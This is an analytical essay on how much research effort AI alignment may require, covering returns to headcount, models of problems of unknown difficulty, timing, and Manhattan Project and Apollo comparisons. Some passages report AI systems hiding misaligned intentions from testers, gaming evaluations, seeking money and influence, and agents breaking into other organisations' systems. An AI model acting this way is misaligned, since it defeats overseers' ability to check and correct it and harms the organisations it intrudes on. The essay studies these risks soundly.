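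Suppose a five-year research programme needs a model that will exist in 20 years, and AGI will arrive in 26. The researchers have a six-year window. If both arrive two years sooner, the window is still six years, because it depends only on the gap between the two dates. Theoretical work that could start today, however, would lose two years. So anyone who thinks the crucial work is theoretical should worry about any acceleration, while those who think it needs near-AGI systems should worry mainly about late acceleration, which could shorten the window.

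Soares accepts a version of this trade. He is more positive about theoretical research on how minds and optimisation work, even though it might also advance AI. He thinks it contributes to the serial part of the work, and that the people doing it are less likely to publish results that speed up the industry. But he doesn't want everyone to switch to it, and he guesses that it won't work.

### Returns to headcount

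Economists usually describe the same problem with a curve that bends gradually, rather than the fixed minimum Soares uses. In many models of research, the speed of progress is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and the exponent λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1 and makes no difference if λ is 0. Values in between allow for duplicated work, since making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing.

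If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If 100 people would take 20 years to solve a problem, 400 would take ten years and 1,600 would take five. The total effort rises from 2,000 researcher-years to 4,000 and then 8,000. An estimate such as "1,000 researcher-years" therefore means little without the size of the field.

| λ | Speed with four times the people | People needed to double the speed | People needed for ten times the speed |
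|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 16 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 0.75 | 2.8 times | 2.5 times as many | 22 times as many |
| 1 | 4 times | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |

At a λ of 0.5, the 21 per cent annual growth in technical staff would speed up the field's progress by about 10 per cent each year. In the short run, new people can even slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who managed software development at IBM, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later (Brooks's law), because the existing staff have to stop and train them.

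The formula gives absurd results for large numbers of people because it has no minimum time. In the example with 100 people and 20 years, it implies that about five billion people could solve the problem in a day. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, criticises the standard growth models for the same flaw. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they would not finish within ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

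Trammell proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide their work and put the results back together. A good simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. This brings the economists' model closer to Soares's, except that Trammell's ceiling on progress rises as people invent better ways to share the work, whereas Soares's 25 years are fixed.

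Few good measurements of λ exist. Progress per person falls both when people duplicate each other's work and when the easy discoveries run out. λ should include only the first effect, but historical records of researcher numbers and results mix the two. Epoch has published estimates of the returns to research, but they don't directly concern language models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to a reanalysis by the Alignment Forum commenter deep, called Epoch's paper pretty good but said he would most like to see a study of language models specifically. Trammell suggests an experiment that could isolate the effect of duplicated work. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time.

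Even a precise λ from such a problem, or from industrial research, might not apply to alignment. A team trying to make a model train faster can measure its progress every hour, and its members can try different changes and keep whatever works. Alignment has no agreed measure of progress to use as the equation's output. Its λ could be higher than industry's, since a field of several hundred people probably duplicates less work than one of a hundred thousand. It could also be lower, if newcomers mostly crowd into the same few topics.

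λ can also change as a field grows. In Soares's model, going from 20 people to 40 halves the time, so λ is 1. Going from 40 to 4,000 saves nothing, so λ is 0. Someone who had measured it while the field was still small would have concluded that hiring worked perfectly.

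## What extra effort buys when nobody knows how hard the problem is

Soares's example and the λ formula both start from a known amount of work, such as 1,000 researcher-years. Nobody knows that amount for alignment, even to within a factor of ten. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a way to estimate what extra effort is worth without knowing that amount.

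### The difficulty threshold

In the model, each problem has a difficulty threshold, *D*. People solve the problem completely when their total effort reaches *D*, and until then they have solved none of it.

Cotton-Barratt meant this for one-off problems that don't resemble any familiar class of tasks. A proofreader can estimate how long a 100,000-word book will take from the rough time per page, but there is no such unit for building a fusion reactor or settling Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers. Another of his examples is writing down a concrete description of human values. Dividing such a problem into smaller questions may not help with the estimate, because one of them could contain nearly all the difficulty.

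By Cotton-Barratt's definition, someone doesn't know the order of magnitude of *D* if there is no amount *X* for which they are more than 30 per cent sure that *D* lies between *X* and 10*X*. On a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten has the same width, their beliefs form a low, wide hump. He replaces the hump with a flat box that runs from *x*, the smallest effort that could plausibly be enough, to *y*, the largest that could plausibly be necessary. In his example, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two across the middle of the range. To meet the 30 per cent rule, *y* has to be at least about 2,000 times *x*.

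The width of the box is ln(*y*/*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Total effort *z* covers the part from *x* to *z*, which has width ln(*z*/*x*). The chance of success by that point is the fraction covered:

chance of success by effort *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Every doubling of *z* adds the same width, so it also adds the same chance of success. This pattern is known as logarithmic returns.

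Suppose that, before anyone started, alignment could have needed anything from 10 researcher-years to five million. The chance of solving it within 5,000 would have been 47 per cent. If researchers reach 5,000 without success, they learn that *D* is higher, so they cut off the left-hand part of the box and scale up the rest. The lower limit *x* then drops out of the calculation, and the chance of success from one more unit of effort is:

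chance from the next unit after *z* = 1 / (*z* · ln(*y*/*z*))

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose researchers have spent 5,000 researcher-years without solving alignment, and the upper limit on the total needed is 1,000 times higher, at five million. These numbers are only illustrative, although 5,000 is within the defensible range for the field so far. Doubling the total effort then gives a 10 per cent chance of success, which is the logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the logarithm of 1,000 (about 6.9). A tenfold increase gives 33 per cent. One more researcher-year gives about 0.003 per cent, or one chance in 35,000.

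The chance that the next doubling of effort solves the problem depends only weakly on the upper limit. It is 15 per cent if the limit is 100 times today's total, and 5 per cent if the limit is a million times today's total. Raising the limit by a factor of 10,000 therefore lowers the chance by a factor of three.

The value of one person's time depends much more on how much useful work has been done so far. Someone who thinks that only 50 of the 5,000 researcher-years were useful, and who still puts the upper limit at 1,000 times the useful total, would give one more useful year about a 0.3 per cent chance of solving the problem, a hundred times the chance if all 5,000 were useful. In this model, the more of the past work people dismiss, the more they should expect from the next researcher who does useful work.

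Cotton-Barratt also considers effort that grows exponentially. If the total grows by a fraction *f* each year, it reaches the upper limit after ln(*y*/*z*)/ln(1 + *f*) years, and each year covers an equal part of the box. With growth of 25 per cent a year, close to the field's recent rate, the example takes 31 years, so each year covers about 3 per cent of the original total probability. If the problem remains unsolved, the chance of success in a given year rises to 5 per cent after ten years and 9 per cent after twenty, because less of the box is left.

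Human researchers alone couldn't sustain 25 per cent annual growth for all 31 years, because the field would need about a million of them in the last year. If the field instead grew by 25 per cent in the first year, to 1,250 people, and then stayed that size, the chance of success within 20 years would be 26 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if growth continued.

### A version without an upper limit

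The box distribution makes success certain by its upper limit of 5 million researcher-years. A field that had spent 4.9 million without success would be sure to succeed within the next 100,000, which is hard to believe. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) had already used a distribution that avoids this problem, applying it to the time until people can see how much more progress AGI needs.

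One of their justifications goes back to the mathematician Laplace. Suppose each unit of effort has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each failure is then evidence that the chance is low, so the estimate for the next unit falls in inverse proportion to the effort so far. The result is a Pareto distribution, in which the next unit of effort after *z* units has a chance of α/*z* of succeeding. The number α (alpha) is higher for problems that people expect to be easier. The chance of success before effort reaches *m* times today's total is 1 − *m*^(−α).

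With α at 0.145, the next researcher-year is worth the same as in the example with the box. The two versions then compare like this:

| Total effort compared with today | Chance of success, box | Chance of success, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 10% |
| 10 times | 33% | 28% |
| 100 times | 67% | 49% |
| 1,000 times | 100% | 63% |

They give similar estimates for the next few doublings but different ones for distant doublings. The Global Priorities Project article favours the box mainly because people may find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value for α. A careless choice of α can badly distort the estimate. Setting it to 1, which looks natural, gives a 50 per cent chance of success from the next doubling, whatever the problem.

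### One hard problem or many smaller ones

For a single problem, logarithmic returns describe only what people should expect beforehand. A graph of the actual results would stay flat until effort reached *D* and then jump. Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many separate problems, the actual results also rise with the logarithm of effort over a reasonable range. He calls this stronger claim the law of logarithmic returns.

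Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 10 researcher-years each, ten that take about 100 and ten that take about 1,000. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten will take about 100 researcher-years in total, the next ten about 1,000 and the last ten about 10,000, so each set takes ten times as much work as the one before.

The logarithmic approximation works if difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, benefits don't depend much on difficulty, and no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Researchers don't have to choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly the same pattern whether they pick the best value first, pick the easiest first, or work on everything at once, though the last method departs from it most. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems that each take 5 per cent more work than the last, doubling total effort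 from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would predict. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

Cotton-Barratt cites evidence for logarithmic returns from several areas. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew steadily over time while resources grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States also came at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially growing spending. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut the cost of a product by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt also includes quality of life, which rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption.

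The examples vary in quality. Other explanations could account for the drug figures, as he acknowledges, and counts of first-rate discoveries depend on someone's judgment of which ones qualify. Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding seems most relevant to alignment. Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in young fields. The square-root relationship corresponds to a λ of 0.5, and alignment is young enough for it to apply, if counting contributors is a fair way to measure progress.

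Whether the law applies to alignment also depends on the field's goal. A developer aiming for AI that can help with research may well see steady returns, because better monitoring, more honest models and tools for inspecting neural networks are each useful without the others. The single threshold fits the view that there is one core problem and that everything else is worth little until somebody solves it.

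### How much easier can one problem be than another?

In 2022 Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, used logarithmic returns to argue that tractability seldom varies by more than a factor of about 100 among the problems people seriously consider. He defines tractability as the fraction of a problem that doubling the resources should solve or, if success is all or nothing, the chance that doubling them solves it. He takes 10 per cent as a typical value.

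A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would have a 1 per cent chance of being solved per doubling of resources. It would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach a 10 per cent chance. Kwa thinks humanity would do better than that on most problems that have a solution, including the Riemann hypothesis and a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would need only one doubling to be solved, and such opportunities are rare. On this reasoning, the tractability of most solvable problems is within a factor of ten of the baseline.

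The box leads to the same conclusion. Doubling the effort would be worth only 1 per cent if the upper limit were about 10^30 times the effort so far. No plausible uncertainty about difficulty is that wide, so anyone who thinks alignment work is nearly hopeless must have some other reason.

Cotton-Barratt had earlier split tractability into three factors that show what the other reasons could be. He multiplies 1/ln(*y*/*z*) by *p*, the chance that the problem can be solved at all, and by θ (theta), an adjustment for whether a solution is within reach yet. For example, *p* is tiny for a perpetual motion machine, and θ is tiny for sending people to other stars, which would clearly take far more work than people have done. Kwa makes similar exceptions for problems with no solution or no plan for finding one, and for jobs such as clearing a heap of rubbish, where each worker removes about the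 same amount.

A reader objected that hardly anybody may be working on a problem because nobody can find a useful way to spend money on it. The reader had looked for organisations working on adaptation to extreme heat and found none to fund. This was a reasonable worry about alignment when the field had a few dozen researchers, but it is harder to defend now.

### Where the model fails

The Global Priorities Project model assumes that a solution exists. Cotton-Barratt said so when a reader asked how long he expected to practise before a spell from *Harry Potter* worked, and added that anyone who doubts the assumption should multiply the model's result by the probability that a solution exists. That probability falls as work continues without success. Suppose that before any work began there was a 20 per cent chance that alignment was insoluble, and an 80 per cent chance that solving it would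 take an amount of work somewhere in the original range of 10 to five million researcher-years. After 5,000 researcher-years without success, the chance that it is insoluble rises to 32 per cent, and doubling the effort gives a 7 per cent chance of success instead of 10 per cent.

Researchers may also be able to see that no solution is near. The formula gives another $100 spent on fusion today a small chance of producing a working reactor by tonight, but nobody thinks it will. If alignment researchers are sure that 10,000 researcher-years won't be enough, the next doubling, from 5,000, has no chance of success, and the one after that has an 11 per cent chance. Today's work is still useful, because one more researcher-year now raises the total by one at every later date, including the date when it reaches *D*.

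A fixed minimum of work distorts the results more. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had worked on a vaccine for it, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have solved the problem, since a vaccine also had to reach billions of people. For alignment, the minimum might be the checking and engineering that any method would require. Suppose this takes 20,000 researcher-years on top of a conceptual part that could take anything from 10 to five million. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 researcher-years then leaves the chance of success at zero, while going from 20,000 to 40,000 raises it to 58 per cent. The opposite case is a slow method that people know will work, which puts a spike of probability at the upper end of the box, but nobody has such a method for alignment.

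The model also doesn't account for serial time, the time needed for research steps that must happen one after another. If Soares is right about its importance, doubling total research effort by hiring more people could help far less than doubling it by allowing more years of work.

Partial success needs a different formula. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* suggests that each doubling of quality-adjusted effort might remove 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining risk. At that rate, 1,000 times as much effort would still leave 35 to 60 per cent of the risk, whereas in the box it would leave none. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, written by a student, uses the 5 per cent figure and acknowledges that nobody has measured it.

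Another commenter on the career post doubts that anyone could write down the true relationship between talent and results. Someone might believe that one brilliant researcher has almost no chance of solving alignment alone, but that the right organisation, with 100 times as much talent, has a good chance. Seven equal steps would describe that poorly. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a model for funders, allows for this by using an S-shaped curve instead, so that early and late work add little and work in the middle adds a lot.

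A broader objection is that the logarithmic curve is only a prior, a starting belief for someone who knows almost nothing about the problem. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much work goes into AI each year and that AGI doesn't exist yet. Davidson's central estimate from this information was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 per cent. These estimates leave out what AI systems can do, which few people would want to ignore when forecasting AGI.

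Alignment researchers also have several thousand researcher-years of results to look at, and many of them have definite views about what is missing. The 10 per cent in the example comes entirely from the choice of 1,000 as the upper limit, so quoting it as a finding about alignment would be a mistake. The model is more useful for testing a claim such as "twice as much research would make no difference". Anyone who believes this needs to say whether they think alignment is insoluble, has a large fixed minimum, or depends on work that the extra researchers wouldn't do.

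### What a deadline changes

If advanced AI arrives on a certain date, an extra researcher-year matters only if it makes the difference by then. With logarithmic returns, the chance of that is inversely proportional to the total effort by the deadline. Continuing the illustrative example, with 25 per cent growth a year:

| Advanced AI arrives in | Total researcher-years by then | Chance of having solved alignment | Chance that one extra researcher-year now is decisive |
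|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9,800 | 10% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 10 years | 47,000 | 32% | 1 in 320,000 |
| 20 years | 434,000 | 65% | 1 in 3 million |

A year of direct work is worth about five times as much if AI is three years away as if it is ten years away. A year's delay would add about three percentage points to the chance of success. Nick Bostrom has modelled when the losses from waiting outweigh the gains.

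Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2014 that people are nearsighted about the future, so early research on a specific risk may address the wrong question or be easier to do later with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later.

Ord made exceptions for work whose benefits build up over time. Correcting a field's direction, training people and making an organisation more effective all help more if done early. Recruitment can grow exponentially, and he thought an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also listed serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, but he was least certain about it. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, far less than Soares's 25 years.

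Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on setting direction and building up the field, and leaving most direct research until later. He relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. If an early hour of work grows with the field at 21 per cent a year, it becomes a hundred hours in about 24 years. That fits Ord's horizon but is too slow for anyone who expects such systems by 2030. The decade he meant has also passed, so even on his schedule the balance should now be moving towards direct research.

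In a later note, Ord added that Cotton-Barratt had shown him a strong reason to do some direct research early. Only people working now can help if the risk comes soon, while many more will be able to help if it comes late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a comparison between AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. He multiplied three ratios and used median guesses from a handful of colleagues:

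- The early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
- Current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, because people can see nearby problems more clearly.
- The late case would receive 10 times as much total work, so each extra unit would count for a tenth as much.

The product is about 3, which favours work aimed at early AI despite the lower probability. But the guesses varied so much that multiplying the lowest values gives 0.1 and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

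Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that all work attracts more work, so that a field which is 1 per cent larger today will still be 1 per cent larger at the deadline. The value of extra work then depends on how likely each case is and how much work it has already received, but not on the date. The medians (0.22 and 3) multiply to 0.66, which slightly favours late AI. In the example with 5,000 researcher-years, a year of work that enlarges the field in this way has a 1 in 35,000 chance of being decisive, whatever the deadline. That is twice the chance for direct work if AI is three years away, but 87 times the chance if it is 20 years away. He expected the truth to lie between the two assumptions, and warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the answer substantially.

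Both calculations assume that preventing a disaster is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a rough research note, questions this. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent better if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, partly because very fast change makes extreme concentration of power more likely. People would therefore need to reduce the risk by 30 to 50 per cent more in the early case to do as much good. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start at once can probably do this. It recommends that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars within a year or two.

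The difficulty of alignment also affects how fast funders should spend, and the direction of the effect depends on when AGI is expected. With its S-shaped curve and a median AGI date of 2030, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* recommends spending about 25 per cent of available capital a year if alignment is easy and 35 per cent if it is hard. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it recommends 15 to 18 per cent if alignment is easy but under 10 per cent if it is hard. These percentages depend on the modellers' guesses about difficulty and returns, but the reversal makes sense because a funder facing a hard problem and a distant deadline can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

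## Comparisons with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who can't estimate how much work alignment needs often compare it to a past project, usually the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon. In both, the US government decided that a technical problem was urgent, spent heavily and succeeded within a decade.

### What the two projects took

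The costs and dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The 2026 figures are its 2008-dollar costs plus 50% for inflation. The workforce figures are those historians usually give.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
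| Cost in 2026 dollars | about $33 billion | about $150 billion |
| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | about 130,000 | about 400,000 |

Another NASA total for Apollo, $25.4 billion, comes to a little under $200 billion today.

The alignment field is tiny by comparison, with roughly 730 technical staff. Spending 0.4 per cent of US GDP on alignment would now cost about $125 billion a year, nearly 70 times the 2026 total for the funders on Manifund's list. Governments have contributed very little so far. The UK's Alignment Project has just over £27 million for some 60 research projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). That would have paid for about two days of the Manhattan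 Project at its average rate of spending.

More than 80 per cent of the $1.9 billion that the Manhattan Project had spent by the end of 1945 went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, rather than on research. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost about 4 per cent, and research elsewhere cost about the same. About two-thirds of the people employed in June 1944 were construction workers. Apollo's budget doesn't separate research from manufacturing, but its largest items were hardware. The Saturn V rockets cost $6.4 billion and the spacecraft $5.9 billion.

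Comparing research labour alone gives a very different result. If Los Alamos grew steadily from about 200 people in April 1943 to about 2,500 in July 1945, it used some 3,000 person-years before the first test. That is close to the middle estimate for all alignment research so far, which is only a few per cent of the whole Manhattan Project when the factories are included. The factories should be included only if alignment has an equivalent, which would most likely be computing power for very large experiments.

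The Manhattan Project's planners originally estimated that it would cost about $148 million from 1942 to 1944, but it cost 15 times as much and took two years longer. Estimates of the effort needed to solve alignment that are based on the project should allow for an error at least that large.

### What people want from a Manhattan Project for alignment

People compare alignment to the Manhattan Project and Apollo to make three separate claims: that it needs as much money and staff as those projects did, that it needs a single directed organisation, and that a problem this hard can be solved by a deadline.

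In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, called for billion-dollar alignment efforts as ambitious as the Moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production. He wanted the world's best machine learning researchers to join them. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, written for the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the time of Donald Trump's return to office, Judd Rosenblatt of the software company AE Studio asked for a massive increase in funding to pursue many neglected approaches to alignment at once. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, repeated a call he had made at a summit in Ottawa that November for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The response he proposed would address AI risk as a whole and include regulation.

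Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed in Politico's *We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (May 2023) that the US government bring the leading AI companies together, make them cooperate on safety research, and have them train and test risky models in secure government facilities. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) suggested a "San Francisco Project" that would gather the brightest minds to solve the technical problem.

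Most of these writers also assumed that the work could be finished in time. Salon's essay called for the problem to be solved before anyone created AGI. Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) quoted forecasters who expected a weak form of AGI in 2026, which left three years for the work. Aschenbrenner looked for research with a plausible path to a solution "in a few years", and OpenAI gave its Superalignment programme four years.

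The deadline claim has the least support. Aschenbrenner's main argument was that the lack of progress by 2023 was almost no evidence of how hard alignment was, because the same amount of effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4 either. This is a good reply to someone who thinks alignment is hopeless, but it gives no reason to expect success within a few years, since a very hard problem would also have shown little progress by then.

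Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. A person who agrees with Soares that the crucial work can't be divided might expect little from the extra staff of a secure, centralised project but still want one because it could stop a race. Rosenblatt wants lots of money for unconventional ideas, which doesn't obviously require military leadership. Secrecy is another complication. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders approved nearly unlimited funding for the Manhattan Project in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it. Similar secrecy would make it harder for rivals to steal from an alignment project, but also harder for outside researchers to check its work.

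Other people want a Manhattan Project to *build* AGI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that people used the phrase both for advancing AI and for constraining it. Rosenblatt's article mentions Jacob Helberg, a member of a congressional commission on competition with China, who wanted a Manhattan Project to win the AI race. In an interview with Lawfare, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety described a similar plan, in which the United States would extend its lead and then build superintelligence. Such a project might spend some of its budget on alignment, but it would also leave less time to solve it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction.

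### Olah's scale of difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, drew a graph with five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is an open question in mathematics, roughly whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The graph's curves show how people with different views spread their probability across the levels. Olah took the idea of spreading probability this way from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Asked how likely the company thought each possibility was, an Anthropic employee answered that its views averaged out to a nearly uniform spread, with no real evidence either way.

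The levels imply different kinds of effort as well as different amounts. If alignment is trivial, developers will solve it in the course of their ordinary work. The steam engine comparison suggests decades of tinkering, in which inventors learned from machines that broke. Apollo suggests an enormous engineering programme that a determined government can fund. P versus NP suggests a missing idea, which more money may not produce any sooner. If alignment is impossible, the only safe choice is not to build the system.

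*How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 forum post, tries to put numbers on the three middle levels. Its author asked AI models for rough estimates:

- Steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, spread over about two centuries. More than half of that was boiler inspection.
- Apollo took 3.3 to 3.7 million, including the earlier rocketry it relied on.
- P versus NP has had 3,000 to 6,000 so far, and the author guesses that a solution might take 6,000 to 60,000 in total.

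With about 3,000 researcher-years already done on alignment, these totals would take roughly this much longer:

| Level | With 730 researchers | With 21% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 16 to 37 years | 7 to 11 years |
| Apollo | 4,500 to 5,100 years | about 35 years |
| P versus NP | 4 to 78 years | 3 to 14 years |

In the Apollo row, the growing field would reach more than 600,000 people. The P versus NP row looks easy only because so few mathematicians work on the problem. According to the post, the scale beyond Apollo measures how much a solution depends on a new way of thinking rather than how much effort it takes. In Soares's terms, that part of the scale is about serial time.

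The estimates are very loose. AI models' estimates of alignment work to date ranged from about 3,500 to 26,000 person-years, and the author couldn't find out why ChatGPT's were consistently higher than Claude's. The levels also measure different things. The steam engine figure covers only safety work, while the Apollo figure covers all of rocketry. Counting everyone who ever improved a steam engine would close much of the gap between the two figures.

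The post then compares progress in alignment with how far each older field had got after the same amount of work. It estimates that alignment has received 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work, using a broader definition than McAleese's. Steam engine safety reached the bottom of that range around 1870, when safety valves worked and thermodynamics was well under way, but three-quarters or more of the labour was still to come. It reached the top around 1900, when the job was nearly done. Rocketry passed through the same range between 1945, with the V-2, and 1954, with an American missile that was not much better. Most informed observers at that point would have said that a Moon landing was decades away. The author thinks alignment has progressed less than steam engine safety had after the same amount of work, but more than rocketry had, so its difficulty is probably between the two.

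One argument that alignment is further along than rocketry was in 1954 is that investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control AGI, whereas nobody was then betting on a Moon landing. This is weak evidence, because investors can make money from AI for years before anyone finds out whether superintelligence can be controlled. The comparison with steam is more useful, because few alignment researchers would say the outline of a solution is already clear.

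### How Anthropic's researchers have used the scale

Hubinger (2025), who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* to explain why he is still worried even though he thinks current models are quite well aligned. He says alignment is at the trivial or steam engine level if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, and he expects them to succeed in that case. But he thinks the Apollo level is still very possible and that there has been little evidence against it. He somewhat doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

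His reason is that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. People can still read and judge what a model did. The misaligned models they have found were bad at hiding it, and often wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning. He worries most about training systems on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because gaining money and influence helps with nearly all of them. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25 per cent. In 2026, agents broke into other organisations' systems, which suggests that more capable systems fail more seriously. But developers did find out about the break-ins, so they don't settle whether researchers now face the hard versions.

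*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that even this level of difficulty could be fatal. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and is said to have driven it into a wall. The essay asks readers to imagine having to build that vehicle correctly the first time or die. A superintelligent system might fail in a way that would be easy to fix, but its makers might no longer be able to fix it.

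Several readers thought this misread the scale. One took the bottom axis to measure person-hours, regardless of how people use them. Another took "steam engine" to mean a world where developers don't have to get everything right on the first attempt. Both readings are reasonable, but a problem can be easy on one and hard on the other, since it might need only a few thousand researcher-years and still allow no mistakes. So someone who says alignment is "Apollo-hard" could be referring to the amount of work required or to the danger of failure.

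### What the engineers knew before they started

The usual objection to the comparison is that the basic science behind both projects was known before they began. *Summary* (2010), a blog post on whether a new Manhattan Project could transform energy, calls them narrowly focused engineering projects whose underlying science was already well developed. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and worked out its basic theory within a year. Newton's laws were enough to calculate a path to the Moon, and the equation for how much fuel a rocket needs dates from 1903. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a training method will still work on a system much more capable than any they have tested.

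This objection is right about the foundations but makes the projects sound easier than they were. When Roosevelt gave his first, tentative approval in January 1942, nobody had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium made in reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the planned design, in which a gun fires one piece of the metal into another. The bomb would have blown apart too early. They reorganised the laboratory around implosion, where explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Nobody yet knew how to do this well enough, but a year later they tested a working implosion bomb. Hanford's first large reactor shut down within hours of reaching significant power, because a by-product of fission was absorbing neutrons. Its builders had left room for extra fuel as a precaution, and adding it solved the problem.

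Apollo had a similar problem with the engines for the Saturn V's first stage, which were prone to violent pressure waves that could destroy them. No theory could predict which design would be stable, so engineers tried one after another for about three years, setting off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the flame would settle.

So large projects can solve research problems on the way, including some they didn't expect. The Manhattan Project also saved time by trying rival approaches in parallel. Because production was uncertain, it made both enriched uranium and plutonium, and it built plants for three different enrichment methods. This parallel work is the best historical support for Rosenblatt's proposal, but it would help much less if every approach lacked the same idea, as with separate attempts at one of Soares's long pieces.

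Running approaches in parallel also requires a way to tell which one has succeeded. Manhattan Project engineers could measure the purity of their uranium, Apollo engineers could see whether an engine held together, and the results of both projects' final tests were unmistakable. A misaligned AI system capable enough to know what its testers want could pass every test they give it, which is why Hubinger's hard cases are hard.

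The Congressional Research Service report also covers a third programme, on energy technology, that is rarely mentioned in calls for a new Manhattan Project. The US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on it between 1974 and 2008, more than Apollo cost, and the results were generally seen as disappointing. The report points to the programme's goals, which were to diversify supply, protect the environment and produce things that companies could sell, and which sometimes conflicted. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, while private buyers decided whether new energy technology was useful.

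Alignment resembles the energy programme in both respects. Researchers disagree about what would count as solving it, and private companies will decide whether to use the results. A government could require companies to use the methods its project approved, but it would find it harder to settle what counts as a solution. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem and that safety will come from many imperfect layers of defence. If so, steady funding like that for aviation safety might be a better model than a crash programme with a defined end point.

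### Whether a test can fail

Both projects could continue after a failure. A fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967, and NASA landed people on the Moon two and a half years later. The Los Alamos staff had a giant steel container built to recover the plutonium if the first test failed, though they didn't use it.

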